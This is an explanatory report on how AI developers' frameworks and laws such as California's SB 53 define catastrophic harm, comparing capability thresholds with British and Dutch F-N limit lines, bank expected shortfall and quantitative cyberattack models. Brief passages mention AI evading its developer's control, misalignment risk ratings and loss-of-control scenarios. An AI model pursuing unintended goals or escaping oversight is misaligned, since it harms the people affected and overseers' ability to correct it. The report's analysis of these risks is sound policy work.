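Most AI companies and lawmakers set a minimum size for the harms they call severe or catastrophic, and treat all harms above that size alike. California's law sets the minimum at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, while OpenAI's policy sets it at thousands. Neither the main company policies nor the laws set a numerical limit on how likely such a harm may be. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards.

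### What counts as catastrophic?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers any "foreseeable and material" risk that an AI model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

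OpenAI published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with this law and with European rules. It uses nearly the same numbers, "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" from a single incident, but leaves out serious injuries. An accident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would pass California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure. (OpenAI gives the figure as one example of severe harm, so it could still count such an accident.)

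New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by significant effects that can spread at scale and that fall on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It doesn't set a minimum number of deaths. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they choose the format, which can be a rating such as "moderate" or a full probability distribution.

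The companies' own policies start at larger harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no general number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and Anthropic addresses California's definition in a separate document. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks" and relies on "Critical Capability Levels".

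| Document | Harm covered | Limit on probability | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number | At "High" capability, safeguards before release. At "Critical", a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | No number | No release until safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable |
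| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The most severe harms; for novel weapons, the scale of COVID-19 or worse | No number | Stronger safeguards and published risk reports, but usually no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Severe harm | No number | Safeguards and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents |
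| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | No number | Large developers publish a safety plan and report incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk, with no death toll | No number | Release only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |

### A minimum without a maximum

A definition such as "more than 50 people" works like the threshold in a yes/no question. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills half of humanity both count as catastrophic, and the developer has the same legal duties to plan for them. Fines under California's law depend on the violation's severity but can't exceed $1 million per violation.

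The lower the minimum, the more room there is above it. Suppose death tolls above each minimum follow a power law, with no toll above 8 billion. The average toll of an event that passes the minimum would be:

| Minimum | Average with α = 2 | Average with α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 deaths (OpenAI's 2026 figure) | 100 | 1.3 million |
| 2,000 deaths (one reading of OpenAI's "thousands") | 4,000 | 8 million |
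| 7 million deaths (roughly the reported toll of COVID-19) | 14 million | 470 million |

With a minimum of 50 deaths, the two tails give averages that differ by a factor of about 12,600. With a minimum of 7 million, they differ by a factor of 33. So we can estimate the size of the harm much more closely when the minimum is high. OpenAI gives a related reason for the high bar in its Preparedness Framework, saying that the most severe risks should get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". The drawback is that a policy with only a high minimum leaves out every smaller disaster, including many that are more likely.

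California's threshold applies to a "single incident", so one accident with 51 deaths would exceed it, but a hundred separate accidents that each killed 40 people and injured nobody else would not, despite a total of 4,000 deaths. For heavy-tailed harms this rule probably misses little, since the largest incidents dominate the total, but it could miss most of the harm from frequent, unrelated failures.

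California's law is also vague about what makes a risk "material". A 10% chance of an accident that kills 60 people adds 6 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies adds about 8,000. A developer who judges materiality by probability alone would plan for the first risk and dismiss the second.

### Levels that partly track size

Capability thresholds can give some indication of the size of harm, because companies often link greater ability to worse outcomes. OpenAI, for example, sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons. At the High level, a model can help novices create known threats, and OpenAI expects attacks to become more likely and more frequent. At the Critical level, a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering of one without human help. OpenAI says this could cause "millions of deaths".

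The High level is therefore mainly about how often attacks happen, and the Critical level is mainly about how bad they could be. OpenAI needs safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, but it would stop developing one at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds. The lower one covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher one covers novel weapons, and a footnote specifies those whose consequences could be as bad as COVID-19's or worse.

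Two levels make a very coarse scale, though, and even a known weapon can cause large-scale harm. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people, whereas smallpox killed around 300 million in the twentieth century. A model that helped novices with either agent could cross the lower threshold.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by requiring that the chance of an accident with more than 1,000 deaths stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. A capability threshold concerns only what a model can do. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's latest models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Their underlying capabilities are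 identical, but the risk from each depends on its safeguards and on who uses it.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

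Righetti's estimates for engineered epidemics, a 0.15% chance a year that rises to 1% if AI can coach attackers, show how this could work.

- Suppose society decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an epidemic.
- The coaching ability would add 0.85 points, so the developer makes that ability a capability threshold.
- Safeguards would have to prevent at least 88% of the added risk, since 0.1 is about 12% of 0.85.
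- Before release, the developer tests whether the model can coach people this well and, if so, whether its safeguards are strong enough.

The developer does not have to estimate each new model's risk from scratch, but the capability threshold now has a stated reason. If new evidence doubled the estimated number of people who would attempt an attack, the developer could work out how much stronger the safeguards need to be.

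However, a risk threshold can leave out the size of the harm, just as a yes/no forecast does. In this example, if an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, as Righetti assumes, an extra 0.1 percentage points means 2,500 expected deaths a year. If AI also made epidemics four times as deadly, the same 0.1 points would mean 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the developer would still be within the limit. A limit that tightens as the death toll rises, as some other industries use, would reduce this problem.

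### Why companies rely on capabilities

The main argument for capability thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to bind a company's decisions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this for now, so they give risk thresholds an indirect role. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if the estimates improve.

Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths at baseline runs from 146 to 35,000 a year, a factor of 240. If a law allowed 5,000 expected deaths a year, nobody could say with confidence whether the world was above or below the limit. A developer with a commercial reason to release a model could choose assumptions that put its estimate below the limit.

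Before release, a developer can test a model's abilities but can't observe how many people will try to misuse it, how many of them the police will catch or how quickly health officials will contain an outbreak. OpenAI requires a danger to be measurable before adding it to its main list, the "Tracked Categories". The danger must also be plausible, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

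This condition can exclude a danger for reasons unrelated to its size. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons on a secondary list in its Preparedness Framework. According to its 2026 framework, outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Building such a weapon also requires material that is very hard to obtain, so the low priority may well be right. But a danger could be likely and enormous and still be left off the main list because nobody has a good test for it.

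Critics answer that setting a capability threshold still requires someone to judge how much risk is acceptable, and that outsiders can't check that judgement without a stated limit on risk. Even a wide range of estimates can show whether a risk is within a limit, if the whole range falls on one side of it. For example, Righetti's whole range would be above a legal limit of 100 expected deaths a year.

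Judgements about capabilities can be subjective too. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In February, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic revised its definition of that threshold in April and July, and says it has "proven difficult to operationalize". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

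Google DeepMind has tried to make its thresholds less abrupt. It says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. These changes allow an earlier response, but adding capability levels doesn't by itself distinguish larger harms from smaller ones.

### From acceptable risk to costs and benefits

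Anthropic's policy has also moved away from a fixed limit on risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the policy's first version set out safeguards to keep catastrophic risk at "an acceptable level". Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise, it has to explain in its regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

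The size of harm matters more when a company weighs benefits against risks than when it enforces a threshold. It can enforce a threshold without knowing how bad the worst outcomes are, but it can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks without some idea of the expected loss.

Anthropic mostly expresses its main conclusions in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as "low" and unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain.

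The change is a useful warning, but readers can't tell how much the expected loss grew. If "low" meant a 0.01% chance that everyone dies, the expected death toll would be about 800,000, compared with 80 million if it meant 1%. Anthropic's "catastrophic" also covers outcomes short of extinction, which widens the range further.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published the most detailed grading of company policies, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

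Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. SaferAI found that almost none of the companies had defined a quantitative risk tolerance (a numerical limit on the risk they accept). Most also failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

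SaferAI gives AI companies partial credit for stating their risk tolerance in words, more for attaching probabilities to described scenarios, and the most for stating it as a numerical probability multiplied by a numerical severity. But if "severity" means the minimum harm in a scenario instead of the average, this product can be far below the expected loss.

The grades are also for older documents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since published new frameworks, none of which sets a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. A score for a written policy is weak evidence about a company's practice, because a company could ignore even an excellent framework.

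### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Much can depend on a single yes-or-no judgment, such as Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher biology threshold.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. A model now crosses it if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To design and deploy a weapon on the scale of COVID-19, the team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it instead of recruiting the specialist.

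Earlier models had come close enough to cause doubt. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, and in September it reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic still introduced protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5, and proposes adding warning levels between the two for models that remove some of the obstacles to a novel weapon.

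For Mythos 5.2, some of the evidence came from exercises in which teams of people worked with the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card:

- Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.
- In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another, about rare earths, 14 of 16 did.
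- No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was.

The first two results suggest that the model saves skilled people a great deal of time. But the threshold requires a model that can replace a leading specialist, and the last two results suggest that this one still can't. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of Anthropic's system cards, agrees with the decision and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement took the model past the threshold.

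He objects to Anthropic's method of collecting many results and then making an overall judgement, and he wants to know what higher number would have changed the answer. He also expects somebody to eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses, producing a sudden jump in what they can do. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

The jump could come after release, if users found a better way to use a model that had already passed its tests. OpenAI allows for this in its framework by treating a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic's policy requires new analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, but a new technique could make an old model more dangerous between releases.

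Even a small chance of error matters when the possible harm is so large. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the "not crossed" decision was wrong, and that a model over the threshold would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 7 million people. That chance of error would add 700 expected deaths a year if such attacks killed 14 million people on average, and about 23,000 if they killed 470 million. (These probabilities are invented, and Anthropic's safeguards would lower the risk.) The answer "not crossed" doesn't show which figure is closer.

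Outsiders could help estimate the chance of error, but they have had little access. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic's decision on that model, but found that it relied heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic had let outside organisations assess other dangers before release, but it disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

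Outside checks may soon become more common. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Unless those standards include a numerical limit on risk, an auditor could check whether a company followed its own procedures but would have no agreed number for judging the remaining risk.

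## How do other industries limit the size of losses as well as their frequency?

British and Dutch safety regulators have used limits that get stricter as the number of deaths rises, and bank regulators have moved to a measure that averages the worst losses. Either approach would provide more information about the size of AI harms than a single threshold does. But both work best when there is a lot of data and a known worst case, which is true only for some of the more ordinary AI harms.

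### From reactor safety to the F-N curve

The limit line comes from nuclear power. In 1967 the British safety expert F. R. Farmer proposed a maximum frequency for radioactive releases of each size, so that larger releases had to be rarer. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that kept to Farmer's line, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

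To compare a reactor with such a line, engineers need frequencies for accidents that have never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated them by breaking each accident into smaller failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree starts from one fault and works forward to its possible outcomes. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in 10. Multiplying these figures gives a serious release once in a million years.

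An event tree ends in many possible accidents, each with its own frequency and death toll. Adding up the frequencies from the deadliest accident downwards gives the F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. It is an exceedance curve with frequencies in place of probabilities. Both axes are normally logarithmic, so equal distances along an axis represent multiplication by the same factor.

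### The British criterion

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical plant next to a housing estate.

The figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

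On its own, the criterion is another single threshold, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, treats it as one point on a line with a slope of −1 on log-log axes. The line is F(N) = 0.01/N, since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01.

Suppose a chemical plant has three possible accidents. All frequencies in the table are per 100,000 years:

| Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of N or more deaths | Limit |
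| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 57 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The plant meets the 50-death criterion, with 7 such accidents per 100,000 years against a limit of 20. It is still over the line because its worst accident is twice as frequent as the line allows. That accident also accounts for two thirds of the plant's expected deaths.

In Britain, operators must reduce a tolerable risk further even when it is below the limit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's guidance valued each death avoided at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned 10 as a possible maximum ratio of cost to benefit. On those figures, operators could have to spend up to £3.3 million on a measure that prevents 0.01 expected deaths a year for 20 years. The size of accidents therefore matters even below the limit, because it affects the number of expected deaths.

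### What the slope means

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general limit as F(N) ≤ C/N^s. C sets the height of the line on the chart, and the line's slope is −s.

At a slope of −1, each tenfold range of deaths may add the same number of expected deaths a year. If a plant's curve ran exactly along the British line, accidents with 10 to 100 deaths would add 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023, expected deaths a year. Accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths would add the same amount, as would those with 100 million to 1 billion.

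At −2, accidents ten times as deadly have to be 100 times as rare, so each tenfold step may add only a tenth as much as the one before. The Dutch line for hazardous plants had this slope, with C = 0.001:

| Deaths | British criterion, extended at −1 | British criterion, extended at −2 | Dutch line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
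| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 100 billion |

Ale (2005) found in *Tolerable or Acceptable* that the British and Dutch systems led to very similar land use and levels of risk, even though the Dutch line looks 500 times as strict at 50 deaths. Britain's line marks the edge of what is tolerable, while the Dutch line was a reference value that local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons.

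A curve with a tail index (α) of 1 runs parallel to a line with a slope of −1. If α is 0.5, roughly as for wars, the curve falls more slowly and eventually crosses the line. A hazard with this tail that exactly met the 50-death criterion would exceed the extended British line tenfold at 5,000 deaths and a thousandfold at 50 million. Comparing a hazard with the whole line can therefore reveal a heavy tail that would be missed at the single threshold, as long as somebody can estimate the frequencies of such large losses.

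The Dutch slope of −2 has a mathematical rationale. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting the average yearly deaths from an activity plus three standard deviations. TU Delft shows how to divide such a national limit among separate sites. Take 1,000 independent sites, each with a small chance p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of total deaths is n√(1,000p), which is much larger than the average when accidents are rare and deadly. For hazardous plants, the national limit works out at 3, so

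3n√(1,000p) ≤ 3, which gives p ≤ 0.001/n²

That is the Dutch line. The square appears because the rule limits the standard deviation.

This reasoning would be fragile for AI. It assumes that sites fail independently. If one shared fault made all 1,000 fail together, the permitted probability would be 1,000 times lower. The standard deviation is also infinite under a power law with α of 2 or less, unless something caps the losses.

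The Netherlands no longer requires authorities to calculate the curve. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) says an evaluation found that the curve poorly matched how officials and citizens see risk. Since January 2024, planners have worked with "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Authorities may still calculate the curve, and they must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* keeps a reference value for such accidents.

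The new system gives more weight to how far an accident could reach. The Dutch government considered limiting the areas to places where the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 100 million, but rejected the idea in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Gezondheid en milieu* (2023). At about one company in three, the boundary for that risk level lies inside the company's site or just beyond it, so councils could have ignored accidents that reach much further.

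### Extending the British line to AI catastrophes

Extending the British line at a slope of −1 to 820 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, would give a limit of 0.01/820 million, or about 1 in 82 billion a year. The LEAP experts' median forecast for a catastrophe of that size by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow. Spread evenly over 24 years, that is about 1 in 2,400 a year, or about 34 million times the limit.

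The extension goes far beyond the criterion's intended range. HSE derived the criterion from one group of industrial sites, and 820 million deaths is 16 million times its threshold. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also applies to a single site, whereas the forecast covers all AI in the world.

Even if we account for the number of sites by giving all AI together the combined allowance of a million chemical plants, the forecast is still 34 times too high. Without extending HSE's limit beyond its original threshold, the experts' yearly rate for the death of a tenth of humanity is about twice the rate that HSE considers intolerable for 50 deaths at one plant. Anyone who accepts both the forecast and the risk is applying a very different standard to AI than HSE applies to chemical plants, though this doesn't show that the forecast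 is right.

### The case against limit lines

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that using limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. They prefer to minimise the average harm from accidents.

One problem is that whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. Høj compares two systems in *F-N Criterion lines* that both just meet a limit of 0.01/N. The first has one possible accident and 0.01 expected deaths a year. The second touches the line at every death toll up to 1,000 and has 0.075 expected deaths a year, 7.5 times as many. If the second system's curve followed the line up to 8.2 billion deaths, that system would have 23 times as many expected deaths as the first.

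The verdict can also change when two systems count as one. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give this example:

- System 1 has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years. System 2 has one that kills 100 people once every 100 years. Each exactly meets a limit of 1/N.
- For the two together, the limit should be 2/N, and the combination should exactly meet it too.
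- But accidents with 10 or more deaths happen 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2. For 100 or more deaths, the figures are 0.01 and 0.02.

The combined system is therefore at 55% of its limit, and an owner of both could let the risks grow by about 80% without exceeding it. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, notes that the reverse can happen when every establishment faces the same limit, because splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities may change whether it passes. A limit for each AI developer would give developers a similar reason to split into subsidiaries.

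The unit of distance used in a limit can also affect which routes pass. The Dutch limit for transporting hazardous materials applied to each kilometre of road. Jongejan compares a 25-kilometre route on which every kilometre just meets the limit with one on which a single kilometre exceeds it fivefold and the rest are much safer. The second route fails, although its total risk is lower.

Another problem with steep lines is that they give deaths in large accidents enormous weight. At a slope of −2, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as 1,000 separate deaths. Høj calculates that if preventing one separate death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, preventing that accident is worth about 7 trillion. For an accident with 10,000 deaths, the figure would be 700 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Høj recommends modelling the indirect effects of large accidents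 instead.

Giving large accidents some extra weight may be reasonable, since one can leave a community unable to function. Jongejan accepts that limit lines are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, but thinks they can still be a practical way to roughly balance safety against other interests. In its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE moved closer to the critics, preferring to use expected deaths because research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight.

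Heavy tails make the critics' alternative less useful, though, because the average harm can then depend mostly on the assumed cap on harm. A limit line at least keeps the better-known part of the curve separate from the part that is guesswork. For AI, it would make sense to report both the curve and the expected deaths, and to state the assumed cap.

A regulator can also forbid any activity that could cause an accident above a certain size. HSE says that society regards the consequences of some risks as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Jongejan describes the equivalent on an F-N chart, a vertical line that limits the size of accidents whatever their frequency. A strict limit of this kind on human extinction would forbid any activity with a non-zero chance of causing it, so someone would still have to decide which chances are small enough to ignore.

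### From value at risk to expected shortfall

Banks hold capital to absorb losses on the assets they trade. Since its 1996 rules, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has let banks calculate this capital with their own models. Those models used value at risk, the loss that is exceeded in a stated share of cases. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases.

Two portfolios can have the same value at risk but very different expected shortfalls:

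| Outcome | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of cases | no loss | no loss |
| 4% of cases | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1% of cases | $12 million | $500 million |
| Value at risk, 2.5% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 2.5% | $10.8 million | $206 million |

The worst 2.5% of cases consist of the 1% with the largest loss and another 1.5% with a loss of $10 million. For portfolio B, the average loss in these cases is (1 × 500 + 1.5 × 10)/2.5 = $206 million. A bank with $12 million of capital could survive any outcome of portfolio A, but would fail in one case in 100 with portfolio B.

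Regulators changed the rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when the capital that banks held against trading losses "proved insufficient", in the Basel Committee's words. The Bank for International Settlements' *Revised market risk framework* lists the move to expected shortfall as one of several reforms, so regulators didn't treat the old measure as the only fault. The committee published the revised capital requirements in January 2019. Its *DIS50 Market risk* gives 1 January 2023 as the effective date of the matching disclosure rules, after a delay.

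The new standard replaced value at risk at the 1% level with expected shortfall for the worst 2.5%. Under a bell curve the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The switch has a larger effect when tails are heavier. Under a power law, expected shortfall is 11% higher than value at risk with α = 3 and 63% higher with α = 1.5.

### Larger errors and harder checks

Heavy tails also make expected shortfall harder to estimate. Suppose a bank has 1,000 independent daily losses and estimates both measures from the worst 2.5%, which is 25 days. The usual large-sample formulas give these standard errors:

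| Distribution of losses | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve | 4% | 4% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 7% | 13% |
| Power law, α = 2.5 | 8% | 20% |

With α at 2 or below, the standard error of expected shortfall is infinite unless losses have a cap.

Value at risk is also easier to check. If a bank's 1% value at risk is right, losses should exceed it on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year, and a supervisor only has to count those days. To check expected shortfall, the supervisor also has to judge whether the losses on those few days were as large as the model predicted, and one extreme day can determine the result. Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* reported that regulators wanted to keep checking banks' models with value at risk even as they replaced it with expected shortfall for setting capital. This looked odd to some, but it is defensible because the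 count tests where the tail begins and expected shortfall estimates how large losses are beyond that point. However, a bank could pass the count every year and still greatly underestimate its worst losses.

### How well does AI meet the same conditions?

A trading desk records a profit or loss every working day, while a chemical plant may never have a disaster. But the plant's tanks hold a known amount of each substance and a limited number of people live nearby, so HSE's guidance could require operators to estimate the largest possible death toll. Jackson and colleagues say that engineers can specify and bound failures in nuclear power and aerospace, but not those of general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings.

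F-N curves suit some AI harms well. Crashes of self-driving cars, for example, happen often, leave records and are usually small, so a regulator could draw a curve for them that allows for faults shared by a whole fleet.

Cyberattacks meet two of the conditions. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) think cyberattacks suit limits that combine likelihood and severity, because organisations already report incidents and small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% respectively might not be. However, attacks have no obvious maximum size. Small attacks also reveal little about the largest ones if those work differently, for example by spreading through a model that thousands of companies share.

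Other industries' methods for limiting losses fit engineered epidemics and loss of control over AI worst, because nobody has a record of repeated cases and the only firm limit on deaths is the world's population. Caputo and colleagues consider the severity of losing control especially hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. For risks that are hard to measure, they recommend tiers based on scenarios, or on capabilities if scenarios don't work either.

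AI has no equivalent of Canvey Island, where ministers judged a particular level of risk and regulators could build on their decision. Caputo and colleagues note that, without regulation, AI companies choose their own risk levels.

The lack of past AI catastrophes doesn't rule out estimating their risk, since the Reactor Safety Study had no reactor catastrophes to count either. It relied on smaller failures, such as those of pumps and valves, which happen often enough for engineers to measure their rates. Testers can likewise measure how often an AI model's safeguards fail, but those rates may not last. Unlike pumps and valves, safeguards face attackers who will keep trying different prompts until one works and then share it with others.

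## Can models of AI harm estimate the distribution of losses?

Models of AI harm can in principle estimate the distribution of losses, but the most detailed ones so far estimate the average yearly harm and how unsure experts are about that average. Neither estimate shows how large the harm could be in a bad year. The models can help people compare safeguards against routine attacks, but they are too uncertain for people to use them to enforce a limit on risk.

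### From a scenario to an expected loss

In December 2025 SaferAI, the non-profit that graded AI companies' safety policies, published nine models of cyberattacks that AI could make easier. They range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build each model from four quantities:

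expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The modelers divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Each step has a probability of success, assuming the attacker has completed the step before. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack works.

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so each one has a best guess and a plausible range. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the expected harm, and repeats this many times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the inputs are connected by a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. An increase in AI's abilities can then raise the chance of success at several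 steps at once.

### Ransomware against small companies

One of the nine models covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A group breaks in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. Without AI, the main inputs are:

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
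| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The ransom figure is an average that includes the roughly 70% of victims who pay nothing.

The steps that can fail have these most likely success rates:

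- break in: 60%
- run malicious code: 50%
- gain administrator rights: 70%
- map the network: 85%
- move to other machines: 65%
- collect data: 90%
- keep a channel open for sending commands: 90%
- copy the data out: 85%
- encrypt the files: 80%

Multiplying them gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year would therefore have about 128 successes in total. If each success causes $815,000 in harm, the yearly harm would be about $104 million.

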